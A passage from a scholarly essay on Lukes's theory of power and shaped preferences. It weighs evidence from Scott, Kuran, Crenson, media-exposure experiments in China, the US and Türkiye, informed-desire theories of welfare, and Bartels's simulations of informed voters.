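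His rule for interpreting silence has a further problem. When he had no evidence from behind the scenes, he interpreted compliance as tactical, whereas Bachrach and Baratz had presumed it was consensual. Lukes objects that this rule assumes the answer to the question at issue.

Feigned and real acceptance can also coexist in one person. Scott rejected, as an alternative to his own view, the idea that people who wear a mask for long enough grow into it. Lukes, following the critic Farber, sees no reason to choose between the two views. In Sedaka, the village Scott studied, he observed that gossip appealed to values that rich and poor shared, and that villagers disputed facts, such as who was rich and who was stingy. A labourer could therefore fake respect for a mean landlord while sincerely believing that a generous one deserved it. His private complaints would show that he resented the mean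 landlord, but they would be weak evidence that he rejected landlords in general.

Lukes adds an example from Friedrich Nietzsche, who imagined slaves in the Roman Empire turning their weakness into a virtue and calling it humility or patience. Lukes does not treat this as history, but it illustrates how people may revise their values to make a hard life bearable, even if their masters never taught them to.

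Scott thought that Gaventa's study supported both theories of false consciousness, and that his own account supplied the "missing element" in the study's explanation of how domination came to seem legitimate. Lukes takes this as a concession that hidden dissent and shaped wants can coexist. Scott's point still has force, because Gaventa could not learn from the miners' public loyalty to Boyle what they said about him at home.

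### Getting something in return

Adam Przeworski's explanation of why workers accept capitalism is a version of Tilly's second answer. He was reinterpreting Antonio Gramsci, an Italian Marxist who had asked how capitalism in the West secured consent, which Gramsci called "hegemony." Przeworski thought that this consent needs a material basis, whereas many readers took Gramsci to mean that the ruling class controls culture and so controls what workers believe.

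Przeworski argued that wage-earners allow owners to keep making profits and, in exchange, expect some of those profits to return to them later as jobs and higher wages. Neither side can violate the other's interests beyond a certain limit for long without provoking a crisis, so workers' consent is always conditional and the two sides have to keep renewing the bargain. Przeworski also argued that a transition to socialism could make workers poorer for years before it made them richer. A worker could then describe socialism in detail, believe it would be better in the end, and still sensibly decide against it.

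Przeworski defined consent as a way of acting rather than as "individual states of mind". This makes consent easier to observe, but the definition covers both a worker who likes the system and one who detests it but sees no better option. He also claimed that mass delusions cannot last, which would mean that the worker who likes the system has not been fooled. That claim seems too strong. Patients let doctors bleed them for some two thousand years, although everyone could see the results. Delusions about wages may not last as long, because workers can count their pay, but it is harder for them to know what they would have earned under a different system.

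If workers consent because of what they receive, their consent should weaken when they receive less. The miners who went on strike after the wage cuts of the 1930s fit this prediction, but so would miners whom the company had taught to judge it only by their pay. The two explanations lead to different predictions only when something other than pay is at stake, such as the dust in the miners' lungs. Workers who have accepted a bargain can say how the dust harms them and why the wage is worth it, while workers whose wants the company has shaped may never have thought of the dust as a harm.

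Tilly's third answer is similar, but with esteem in place of money. Suppose a millhand plays the cornet in the mill's brass band and his standing in the town depends on it. He may defend the mill warmly, in private as well as in public, without having any settled opinion about smoke. Esteem would be the better explanation if his loyalty to the mill faded after the town set up its own band, but not if he joined the new band and still thought the smoke was a good thing.

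### Hiding what one wants

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's wants because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he distinguished a person's private preference from the public preference she expresses. The pressure may come from neighbours as well as from a government. So unlike Scott's slaves, who share their contempt with each other, Kuran's citizens who hide the same opinion may each believe they are almost alone in holding it.

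Kuran used a simple model in 1991 to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone. Each person has a threshold, which is the share of the population that must already oppose the government openly before she will do so herself. Suppose the thresholds in a society of ten people are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent. The first person protests whatever the others do, but that is only 10 percent of the population and the next person needs 20, so nobody follows. If an official then insults the second person and her threshold falls to 10 percent, she joins. That raises the share to 20 percent, which meets the third person's threshold, and the others follow in turn until nine of the ten are protesting.

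Eight of those nine people still have their original thresholds. A researcher who had counted protesters a day earlier would have reported that 90 percent of the society was content.

The model shows that hidden dissent could produce such a collapse, but not that it did so in any particular country. Kuran cited a survey taken four months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 76 percent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them totally by surprise. This fits the idea that people did not know each other's opinions. They may also have been surprised that the Soviet Union did not send troops, as it had to Hungary in 1956.

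In the short run, preference falsification is a rival explanation to the third dimension, because people who hide their wants still have them. Kuran argued that over a longer period it can change private wants as well. When everyone conceals an objection, children grow up without hearing it, and it may never occur to them. Their wants would then have been shaped by the ordinary caution of parents and neighbours, without anyone planning it. A researcher who found the children sincerely content would still have to find out what their parents had been afraid of.

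Researchers can sometimes measure how many people hide their real opinions. In a list experiment, an interviewer reads out several names and asks how many the respondent supports, without asking which ones. A random half of the respondents hear a list with one extra, sensitive name, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who support that person. Timothy Frye and colleagues did this in Russia in early 2015 and estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80 percent, within ten percentage points of the share who said they supported him when asked directly. Fear of the interviewer therefore explained little of his popularity. The experiment could not show whether state television had created that popularity.

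### Telling the explanations apart

Three kinds of observation help to distinguish shaped wants from other explanations of compliance. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for compliance.

| Explanation | What people say in private | What they do when dissent becomes safer | Whether they can describe an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden resistance | They mock or condemn the powerful among trusted equals | They bring existing resistance into the open quickly | Yes, often the present order reversed |
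| Preference falsification | They object, perhaps only when their answer is anonymous | They wait, then switch suddenly once enough others have | Yes |
| Force or the cost of resisting | They complain | They act soon, if they have the means | Yes |
| Compensation | They say the bargain is worth it | Little, unless the benefits shrink | Yes, and they can say why it would cost them more |
| Esteem or identity | They take pride in their place | Little, until they can find esteem elsewhere | Often, but as a loss of standing |
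| Inertia | They have little to say | Little, until something disrupts their routine | Perhaps, if somebody asks |
| Resignation | They complain and see no point in acting | They wait until others succeed | Yes, but they think it impossible |
| Shaped wants | They defend the arrangement or see nothing to discuss | Little, unless their beliefs change | Often not, or only as something absurd or wrong |

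Private talk is the most useful of the three because it separates shaped wants from fear and hidden resistance. American Anthropologist's *Theorizing Everyday Resistance and Political Transformation* treats the gap between the public and hidden transcripts as a measure of how far control over the poor extends. But people also have an audience when they talk privately. A labourer who secretly admires his landlord may join in mocking him to keep his friends, so a researcher who hears only group gossip can overestimate dissent.

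The speed of a change is harder to interpret. If the mill's owner dies and the council bans smoke within a month, the residents had probably wanted a ban for years, but they may instead have changed their minds in those few weeks, after reading the report on coughs that he had suppressed. A sudden change also creates new pressure to conform. After a revolution, former supporters of the old government have strong reason to say that they always hated it, so their recollections are poor evidence of what they used to want.

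The ability to describe an alternative counts against the thin theory more than the thick one. A Victorian wife could easily have imagined women voting and thought the idea disgraceful. Being unable to describe an alternative is also ambiguous evidence, since residents may have no answer when asked about smoke controls simply because no town they know has any.

Compensation and shaped wants are the hardest explanations to tell apart. In both cases the residents defend the mill in private and do nothing when complaining becomes safe. Asking them for their reasons may not help, since both groups will mention wages. The researcher can check whether smoke controls would really put them out of work, and whether they know what soot does to lungs. If they are wrong on both points and the mill's newspaper misled them, she has a good case that the mill shaped their wants, but if they are right on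 both, she has no reason to think so. If they are right about the jobs but do not know about the harm to their lungs, she cannot say whether they would still accept the bargain until they hear the facts from someone other than the mill.

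## Taking the influence away to see what people then want

Residents who have made a fair bargain with the mill and residents whom the mill has misled may give a researcher the same answers. She can learn more by finding out what people want without the mill's influence. She can compare people under it with similar people who aren't, or follow the same people before and after it ends.

Both comparisons can go wrong because two towns always differ in other ways, and other things besides the newspaper change after the mill sells it. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing at random who escapes the influence. If the groups are large, random choice makes them alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Researchers call the people they keep away from an influence a holdout group.

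Suppose the newspaper closes and the residents start asking for smoke controls. They may be returning to something they wanted before the mill influenced them, or they may have wanted it all along and kept quiet. In either case, the mill was suppressing a wish they already had. The want may also be new and come from whatever they now read instead. The researcher has then learned that different news produces different wants, but she still has to explain why the later wants should count as the residents' own. To tell these cases apart, she needs a record of what people wanted before the influence began, or of what they said in private while it lasted, and she usually has neither.

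### Crenson's cities

Lukes's main example is Crenson's comparison of Gary, US Steel's town, with East Chicago, which passed its smoke ordinance thirteen years earlier. Crenson first checked that pollution levels and population make-up alone could not explain why some cities acted later than others.

Gary also had a strong party organisation, which East Chicago lacked, and this difference could explain Gary's delay. Crenson's interviews with leaders in 51 cities suggest that strong parties generally held the issue back, because clean air gives a party machine few favours to hand out, but helped it along where industry had a reputation for power. Since Gary's industry had that reputation, its party should have brought the ordinance forward, which makes the company a likelier cause of the delay.

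But the evidence for such rules from the 51 cities is weak. Lukes reports in a note (p. 155) that most of Crenson's correlations lay between 0.20 and 0.40, and the highest was 0.61. A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and 1 means that they go together perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one that goes with variation in the other, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9 percent of the differences between cities. With only 51 cities, a correlation of 0.2 could easily arise by chance. In the same note, Lukes calls Crenson's hypotheses "highly plausible" but only weakly supported, though in his main text he declares the counterfactual justified.

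Crenson also found that cities preoccupied with business and industrial development tended to ignore dirty air. He took this as a sign that one issue can push another off the agenda, but the same pattern would appear if people in those cities had weighed jobs against smoke and preferred the jobs. Gary doesn't allow a comparison of what people wanted before and after US Steel's influence was removed, because the company kept that influence. Air pollution finally became an issue there largely because the state or federal government threatened to act, and US Steel still influenced what the ordinance said.

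### When authority slackens

Lukes also recommended watching people in "abnormal times", as Gaventa did in the Appalachian valley he studied. Lukes took the idea from Gramsci, whose example was the Church in the French Revolution. Gramsci thought that a church keeps its followers by constantly repeating its arguments, and that the Church's losses were "incalculable" when the Revolution broke its contact with the faithful. This suggests that much of their faith depended on the clergy, but not that it was insincere. Someone who moves to a town without a choir may stop wanting to sing, even if their old choir never deceived them about singing.

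The one modern example, the Czechs in 1968, takes up a single sentence of the book. The Communist leader Alexander Dubček relaxed censorship that year, and people criticised the regime and asked for more freedom until Soviet-led troops invaded in August. The speed of the change suggests that many had held these opinions for years, and older people could remember living in a democracy. But people were also reading a different press and listening to reformers inside the party, who promised a better kind of socialism. Some may have first wanted this that spring. Lukes gives no way to distinguish the people who had been waiting for change from those the reformers won over.

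Caste in India is a harder case for Lukes, because many observers have thought it rests on a genuine consensus over values that outsiders reject. His evidence is what people do in ordinary times when they see a chance to leave a low position. The anthropologist M. N. Srinivas found that a low caste could rise within a generation or two by giving up meat and alcohol and copying the rites of the Brahmins, the highest caste. Lukes foresees the objection that people who try to rise within the caste hierarchy accept the hierarchy itself. He replies that their conduct still contradicts the official doctrine, which holds that birth fixes a person's caste for life. That seems right, but it shows only that they rejected their own position, and they may still have thought that there should be a hierarchy.

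Voting and conversion are better evidence. Lukes cites A. H. Somjee's study of a village where, over five successive council elections, respect for age and family standing declined and castes voted less as blocs. People treated as "untouchable" also left Hinduism in large numbers for religions that preached equality. The best-known case is the mass conversion to Buddhism that B. R. Ambedkar led in 1956. Twenty years earlier he had told his followers that a religion that would not let them into its temples did not deserve to be called a religion. People who believed they deserved their rank would have had little reason to follow him, so the conversion is good evidence that the converts did not believe this. Far more people stayed, and their reasons are harder to know. The medieval conversions to Islam, which Lukes also cites, are weaker evidence, because Muslims had just conquered the cities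 where they took place and converts may have wanted the new rulers' favour.

The influence on the women in the Andhra Pradesh groups was more a set of conditions than a doctrine. Lukes quotes Nussbaum on women who have no property rights, no schooling and no legal right of divorce, and who will probably be beaten if they look for work outside the home. If such a woman praises modesty and self-denial, Nussbaum doubts that this is "the last word on the matter". Members of the groups soon stopped praising these virtues. Sincere beliefs held since childhood seldom disappear in a few meetings, so some members had probably doubted the traditions for years. Others may have learned to see their lives differently. Nussbaum describes another Indian woman whose husband drank, wasted their money and hit her, and who had no sense of being wronged. If a group had taught her to feel wronged, it would have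 given her a new and justified grievance.

The groups were themselves also an influence on the women, which is Benton's third-source problem. Women who were already restless may also have been the first to join, so a researcher would need to compare members with similar women who had wanted to join and could not.

### Uncensored internet in Beijing

Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, arranged such a comparison by lifting internet censorship for some Chinese students and leaving it in place for others. They recruited students in Beijing who had no way around the Great Firewall, which blocks many foreign websites, and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group of 313 received 18 months of free access to software that bypassed the firewall. Another 650 received the same access and four months of encouragement to read foreign news. A third group of 328 received only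 the encouragement, to check whether it changed their answers by itself, and 185 students received neither. Chen and Yang also followed 331 students who already used such software.

Nearly half of the students who received only the software never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time on the blocked news sites. If the students had already wanted to read blocked news, the software would have been enough to get them reading it.

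Fear does not explain this well. The students knew that the software recorded their browsing, yet 77 percent of the men and 62 percent of the women used it to look at pornography at least once. At the start, Chen and Yang also ran a list experiment like the one in Russia. They estimated from it that 69.7 percent of the students distrusted the central government, and 68.9 percent said so when asked directly. The students were therefore fairly open about their opinions, and most were already sceptical. Censorship had not made them admire their government, though it may have helped keep them incurious about foreign newspapers.

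The encouragement changed this. For two months the researchers sent newsletters that described blocked news sites and explained that foreign and domestic outlets often reported the same events differently. For two more months they quizzed the students about the front page of the Chinese edition of the New York Times and paid $2.50 for a correct answer. The students kept reading foreign news until the experiment ended, a year after the payments stopped, and came to trust it more. At the end, about 23 percent of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access.

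They had also become more pessimistic about the Chinese economy, more critical of the government and more likely to want its institutions to change. More of them planned to go abroad for graduate study, though they were no more likely to protest. When Chen and Yang ranked everyone on all these measures together, the median student with access and encouragement had moved moderately, from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

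The students can hardly have recovered an earlier taste for foreign news, because the firewall had been running since 2003, when most of them were children. Access alone did not bring out a taste for it, which counts against a hidden one. So the taste was probably new, and the researchers had helped to produce it by choosing a newspaper and paying people to open it. The American Economic Association reports Yang as saying that, to counter censorship, "we need to tell people where to look". A censor also tells people where to look, so a defender of the students' new opinions needs some other way to distinguish the researchers from the censor.

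There are at least two good reasons to give the students' later opinions more weight. The researchers added a source and took none away, so the students could still read everything they had read before, whereas the firewall removes sources. The students also kept reading when nobody was paying them, which comes close to Connolly's test of choosing after having lived with both results. But both reasons concern the quality of the influence, and the students were under some influence throughout.

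Chen and Yang conclude that censorship works partly because the regime fosters an environment in which citizens do not ask for uncensored news. This is close to the third dimension of power, and it is plausible because a short period of exposure raised demand so much. But students in countries without censorship also neglect foreign political news. To show that the firewall had lowered demand, Chen and Yang would have needed a comparison group of similar students who had grown up without it.

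### Paying people to change the channel

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that the Beijing experiment inspired theirs in the United States. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News, a conservative network, and very little of its more liberal rivals. Then they paid some of the viewers to watch CNN instead.

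Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, reports that the 763 participants were 54 years old on average and watched about 14 hours of Fox's evening programmes a week. The researchers offered about 40 percent of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN in September 2020, two months before the presidential election. This group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week and took quizzes to confirm that they had watched.

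According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, the paid group was 6 points more likely than the others to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better, 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. Their rating of Donald Trump fell by about 3 points, but Broockman and Kalla told Picot that they saw no effect on how people voted.

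These changes are small. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), which compares them with a field experiment from the 2024 election, reports that opinion of Trump fell by about 0.07 standard deviations, enough to move a person in the middle of the group past about 3 in every 100 of the others. The viewers also changed their minds about facts more than about what they wanted. Lempinen reports that their attitudes to policing, race and climate change stayed largely the same. Still, Fox had left out things that its own loyal viewers treated as relevant once they heard them. The viewers also came to doubt that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad, though they trusted CNN no more than before.

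Two months later, most of the viewers had gone back to Fox and nearly all of the change had disappeared, though Kalla told Yale Alumni Magazine that the later data were inconclusive. The old opinions may have been the viewers' own and come back once the payments stopped, or Fox may have taught them the same opinions a second time. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the opinions and the influence returned together. It also could not show what the viewers would have thought without partisan news, because nobody in either group had gone without it for the month.

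A larger experiment in Türkiye, where the government influences most large news outlets, exposed people on both political sides to news from the other side. Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025), in *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, recruited 4,720 people through online advertisements in 2021 and 2022 and assigned most of them either to a control group or to a news outlet from the side they opposed. For seven months, those assigned an opposing outlet followed it on social media, received its headlines once a week and could earn money in monthly quizzes about its stories.

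Government supporters who read opposition outlets became 6 percentage points less likely to say they would vote for the ruling party, mostly because they became undecided. Opponents who read pro-government outlets became 5 points more likely to say they would vote for the ruling party and 6 points less likely to back the opposition. When Bowles and colleagues surveyed the participants again, more than a year after the experiment, only the change among the government's opponents had lasted.

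This is a problem for anyone who treats a lasting want as a real one. The students in Beijing kept their new opinions, which seemed a reason to take those opinions seriously, but by the same rule the Turkish opponents' new support for the government would also count as real. Bowles and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. The pro-government outlets covered more subjects, and readers found them more informative and entertaining, so people who came for other news absorbed the politics too. Participants whose political views had been weaker also became less committed to democratic principles after reading these outlets.

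The Turkish result is better evidence for the causal half of Lukes's claim than anything he cites, because it shows, by comparison with a control group, that government-aligned media won over people who had initially opposed the government. It does not show that the media misled them. Some may have read fair reports of things the government had done well, and a researcher would have to examine the stories to find out. Bowles and colleagues coded about 150,000 of them and found strong political bias, but that does not show which stories changed a given reader's mind.

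### Leaving social media

Paying people to give up a source without replacing it comes closer to simply removing an influence. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American Facebook users $102 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They compared them with users who would have accepted the same offer but did not receive it. People who left Facebook spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and felt slightly happier.

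After being paid to leave Facebook for a time, participants used it about a fifth less than the comparison group, and they asked for less money to give it up again. So part of their wish to use Facebook had depended on using it. Many were old enough to have had a social life before Facebook existed and may have returned to old habits, while others may have found new ones. Either way, they had now tried living with and without Facebook, so their later choice was more informed. But the experiment left out the people most attached to Facebook, who would not leave for $102.

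Removing an influence can also have no visible effect, which does not prove that the influence did nothing. Before the 2020 election, researchers took political advertisements out of some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds, and *How social media creators shape mass politics* reports that experiments with such advertising found negligible changes in political attitudes. The advertisements may not have persuaded anybody, or the users may have formed the same opinions from television, friends and the rest of the feed, which they still had. The mill's newspaper and the town's church posed the same difficulty.

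Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues describe a different complication in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). They asked American college students how much money they would need to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students stayed. The averages were $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, which suggests that the students valued both. But when the researchers asked about a case in which the other students would leave too, the students would on average pay $28 to have everyone, themselves included, off TikTok and $10 to have everyone off Instagram.

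These preferences are consistent, because a student who leaves alone misses what her friends are doing, and if everyone leaves there is nothing to miss. The platforms could have kept these students without changing what they want, because each would lose out by leaving alone. The students are like the steelworker who accepts the smoke because his town cannot afford to act by itself. A researcher who removed the influence from one student at a time would have found a strong attachment to TikTok, but would not have learned that many of the same students wished it did not exist.

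## What people would want if they were better informed

Most people would take the Beijing students' later opinions more seriously than their earlier ones, because the students knew more when they formed them. Several philosophers have developed this idea into a theory of what is good for a person. In its simplest form, something is good for you if you would want it with full information, whatever you want now. A researcher in the mill town who accepts this theory has less to work out, because she needs to know only what the residents would want if they knew what the mill has kept from them, not who they would be without it.

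The theory is attractive because it accounts for ordinary mistakes about what would benefit us. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that the marriage would be unhappy and would not benefit her. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it but would still benefit from eating some if he would love the taste. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who judged between two options by asking which one people fully acquainted with both prefer. Connolly's definition of interests is closely related.

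### Brandt's therapy and Railton's adviser

The American philosopher Richard Brandt turned this idea into a procedure. According to Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), Brandt proposed that "good" should mean rational to desire, and that a desire is rational if a person would have it after "cognitive psychotherapy". In this process, the person repeatedly and vividly pictures all the information that could change what he wants, drawing on the accepted science of the day, other facts that public evidence supports, and logic. Nobody may influence the process through prestige, moral language, rewards or punishments.

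Under Brandt's test, a millhand who likes smoke because it means wages would repeatedly call to mind the medical evidence on soot and the mill's accounts. His liking would be rational only if it survived. Chen and Yang paid students for correct answers about the news, which broke Brandt's rule against using rewards.

The procedure should work well on wants that rest on false beliefs, but feelings learned in childhood can persist however many facts a person learns. If the fundamentalist Christian still refused treatment after the therapy, Brandt would have to call her refusal rational, no matter how her church had produced it. She could also object to the therapy itself, because Brandt allows only facts supported by public evidence and so leaves out damnation, which she thinks is the most important fact about her choice.

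A fully informed person has different needs from the rest of us, and would have no use for a guidebook, for instance. So Peter Railton, another American philosopher, asked instead what your informed self would want your actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. An informed Lonnie, considering the actual Lonnie's situation, would want him to want clear liquids. Fumagalli (2025) points out in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that even critics of the theory consider this an improvement.

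Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that your informed self cannot want you to have a desire that would be irrational for you, and so can recommend only what it could reliably explain to you. Suppose the believer's informed self knows that she would be glad of the treatment ten years later. Telling her so would not give her the experience of those ten years, and she might reasonably attribute the message to the devil.

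### Whether one person could know every life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach "unworkable". To compare two lives, an adviser has to know what each is like from the inside, but having some experiences makes it impossible to have others. In his example, someone who has sampled many kisses can no longer find out what a kiss would be like for a person who had never kissed anybody. Similarly, an adviser who remembers life as an atheist cannot also know what it is like never to have doubted.

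The order of learning matters too. If the adviser tries out lives in turn, a year in a quiet village will feel different after ten years in a city than it would have before them. Two advisers could then know the same things and disagree only because they had learned them in a different order, and nothing in the theory favours one order over the other. Wiping the adviser's memory after each life and restoring it all at the end would remove this effect, but the adviser would then have to weigh all the remembered lives from a single temperament, and it is unclear whose. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's conclusion that the limitations the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value", so an adviser who had never had them might not care about what we care about.

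Velleman himself objects to Brandt's word "vividly". A person can learn the same fact about soot from a column of death rates, a photograph of a lung or a widow's story, and each will move him differently. Brandt needs one of these to be the right way of picturing the fact. This seems to me the most awkward objection in practice, since a newspaper owner chooses how to present facts every day.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asked why anyone should defer to a fully informed adviser. The choices that trouble people most are often between lives that would make them into different people, and she doubts that any single viewpoint allows a comparison of those lives. To appreciate each one, the adviser would have to take on one character after another. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, compares such an adviser to a chameleon. The steelworker might well ask why its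 wishes should have any bearing on his own interests.

Norlin replied that Rosati had not shown such an adviser to be impossible. That is true, but the theory also needs the adviser to give a single answer, and an adviser could exist and still give conflicting ones. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) answers the objection that the adviser would be too unfamiliar by counting a person's ideals among her motives, so that her informed self has to respect them. This makes the adviser more familiar, but if a church or a mill gave her those ideals, it also influences the advice. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives up the search for a single authority and concludes that people can choose how much weight to give the verdicts of various imagined selves.

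Fumagalli's reply is more useful to a researcher. He thinks the objections succeed against a standard of full information but fail against a modest one, which requires only that people have accurate information about their options and reasonably consistent preferences. A researcher can check both, for example by asking factual questions to see whether people understand the choice. How much people need to know may vary from case to case, and Fumagalli accepts that judging this involves values.

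One way of applying the modest version fails in the cases Lukes cared about. Fumagalli cites the economist Douglas Bernheim, who lets an observer dismiss a choice as a mistake if the person's understanding of the options conflicts with the information available to her and she would choose differently without that error. In the mill town, nobody could read the suppressed report on coughs, so a resident who thinks the soot is harmless has made no mistake in Bernheim's sense. The more thorough the censorship, the fewer mistakes an observer will find. The researcher therefore also has to count information that somebody withheld.

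### Why informed wants should count for more

David Enoch argued in 2005 that the theory has no good reason to prefer informed wants. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because it helps the watch show the correct time, which does not depend on the watch. But if people's wants are what make things good for them, there is no independent truth for better-informed wants to match more closely.

Sobel attacked the theory earlier but defends it here. He says the information consists of plain facts about what an option would be like. Someone running an ice-cream tasting has people cleanse their palates between flavours so that they taste each one properly, without supposing that there is a correct favourite. A want based on false beliefs about an option is, in a sense, not a want for the option as it really is.

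Asking what people would want if they were better informed gives a researcher a better argument. If a resident likes the smoke because she believes it is harmless, the researcher can say that the resident does not want the smoke that is actually falling on her street, without claiming to know what is good for her. The argument does not apply to an old man who knows what the soot does and would rather stay near his friends.

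### Simulating informed voters

Political scientists cannot put an electorate through Brandt's therapy, but they have used surveys to estimate how it would vote if it knew more. Bartels (1996), in *Uninformed Votes*, compared actual votes in American presidential elections with those of a hypothetical "fully informed" electorate. He was testing the comforting ideas that voters who know little get by on cues and that their errors cancel out. Samuel Popkin thought, for example, that Mexican American voters could learn something about President Gerald Ford from his attempt to eat a tamale with the husk on. Bartels, in *How smart is the American voter?*, remarks that neither he nor Popkin knows whether this was a reliable test.

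Bartels used surveys from the six elections between 1972 and 1992. Interviewers had rated how well informed each respondent seemed on a five-point scale, which he converted into a score W between 0 and 1. For each election he then estimated the chance that voter i chose the Republican over the Democrat:

P(i votes Republican) = Φ[ Wᵢ (Xᵢ · β₁) + (1 − Wᵢ) (Xᵢ · β₀) ]

Xᵢ stands for the voter's traits, such as age, race, sex, income and religion. β₁ is the weights these traits have for a fully informed voter, and β₀ is the weights they have for a wholly uninformed one. The weights for everyone else are a mixture of the two. Φ, the cumulative normal function, turns any number into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50 percent and 1 becomes about 84 percent.

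To simulate the informed vote, Bartels set each voter's information level, W, to 1 and left their traits alone, which reduces the formula to Φ[Xᵢ · β₁]. An elderly Catholic widow, for example, keeps her age, religion and income, and the model predicts her vote as if she knew as much as the best-informed people like her. Because the model has two sets of weights, information can move different groups in opposite directions. Bartels thought it too restrictive to assume that information makes everyone more Republican or everyone more Democratic.

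A small invented example shows the arithmetic without the curve. Suppose that 1,000 residents of the mill town vote on smoke controls.

| | Millhands | Shopkeepers |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 600 | 400 |
| Well informed | 120 | 240 |
| Support for controls among the well informed | 70% | 40% |
| Support for controls among the rest | 30% | 60% |

Well-informed millhands know what soot does to lungs, and well-informed shopkeepers have worked out what soot controls might cost their trade. Among the millhands, 84 well-informed people and 144 others support the controls. Among the shopkeepers, 96 well-informed people and 96 others support them. The controls fail with 420 of 1,000 votes, or 42 percent.

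In the simulation, all millhands support controls at the 70 percent rate found among well-informed millhands, and all shopkeepers at the 40 percent rate found among well-informed shopkeepers. The controls then pass with 420 votes from millhands and 160 from shopkeepers, or 58 percent. Polling only the well informed would have given 50 percent, because two-thirds of them are shopkeepers. The chance of supporting controls rises by 40 points for 480 millhands and falls by 20 points for 160 shopkeepers. The average change is 22.4 points per resident, but total support rises by only 16 points because some of the changes cancel out.

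Bartels estimated how people would have voted in presidential elections if they had been fully informed. An individual's actual probability of voting for a candidate differed from this prediction by about ten percentage points on average. Much of this cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. Bartels later wrote that actual choices fell about halfway between fully informed ones and coin flips. If his model is right, voters' lack of information affects both individual choices and candidates' shares of the vote.

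Scott Althaus, an American political scientist, applied a similar method to policy questions in the 1988 and 1992 election surveys. His simulated public tended to be more progressive than the real one on some issues, such as social questions, and more conservative on others, favouring a smaller role for government, for example. In *The Impact of Information Effects*, a chapter from a 2003 book, Althaus (2010) relates the method to the old problem of when people's opinions conflict with their interests. He lists Lukes beside Marx as someone who thinks interests can be identified without asking people, which is unfair to Lukes's 1974 text, where B is the judge of B's own interests.

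### When the well informed are a poor guide

Every such simulation assumes that the well-informed members of a group show what the rest would want if they knew as much. In the mill town, some millhands may have read about soot because their children were already coughing. The model adjusts only for the traits in the survey, which did not record whether a respondent had a sick child. Suppose the facts would raise support among the other millhands only from 30 to 40 percent. The controls would then get 436 votes, or 43.6 percent, and fail after all.

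The political scientist Matthew Levendusky took up this problem in 2011. He compared well-informed people with less-informed people who closely resembled them, and followed the same people over time. He found much smaller effects of information than the earlier simulations had implied. Several field experiments in Africa and Latin America, coordinated by Thad Dunning and colleagues, had similar results. The experiments gave voters information about their politicians' performance shortly before elections, and Dunning and colleagues reported in 2019 that on average it did not change how people voted. But facts about one politician are much less information than people get from a lifetime of following the news, so the experiments do not refute Bartels.

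Defining "fully informed" is a bigger difficulty for anyone studying the third dimension. In Bartels's model it means the top of the interviewers' scale, and an interviewer may mistake a confident manner for knowledge. Even a good quiz on public affairs would not identify anyone who knows what the report on coughs says, because nobody in town has read it. The residents with the best scores may also be the newspaper's most faithful readers, so giving everyone those residents' opinions could produce a simulated town that likes the smoke more than the real one does.

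The political scientist Martin Gilens showed in 2001 that general political knowledge is a poor substitute for knowing the facts relevant to a particular policy. He told some randomly chosen survey respondents that the crime rate had been falling, and told others how little of the federal budget goes to foreign aid. Compared with respondents who weren't given these facts, those told about crime were less supportive of spending more on prisons, and those told about foreign aid were less supportive of cutting it. The facts had the greatest effect on people with the most general political knowledge, whose opinions Bartels and Althaus had used as the standard.

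For the mill town, an experiment like this is much better than a simulation. The researcher can give the report on coughs to randomly chosen residents, then ask all the residents about smoke controls. But she decides which facts to hand out. A report on coughs and an estimate of how many jobs the controls would eliminate might both be accurate, yet move the same millhand toward opposite views. She could hand out both, and let the mill and its opponents check each other's evidence.

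## Deliberative polls as a test of considered preferences

If the mill and its opponents check each other's evidence before the residents hear it, the researcher has taken the first step towards a deliberative poll. James Fishkin, an American political scientist, developed this kind of survey to find out what people would think about an issue if they had the time and opportunity to study it. Most people don't study issues this way, and Fishkin does not blame them, because one opinion among millions rarely changes anything and it makes sense to spend their time on other things. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* uses the term "rational ignorance" for this.

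A deliberative poll measures considered preferences, meaning what people prefer after weighing information and opposing arguments with others. Lukes thought people could identify their own real interests under conditions of relative autonomy, and he gave democratic participation as his example. A deliberative poll therefore looks like an attempt to create those conditions.

### How the method works

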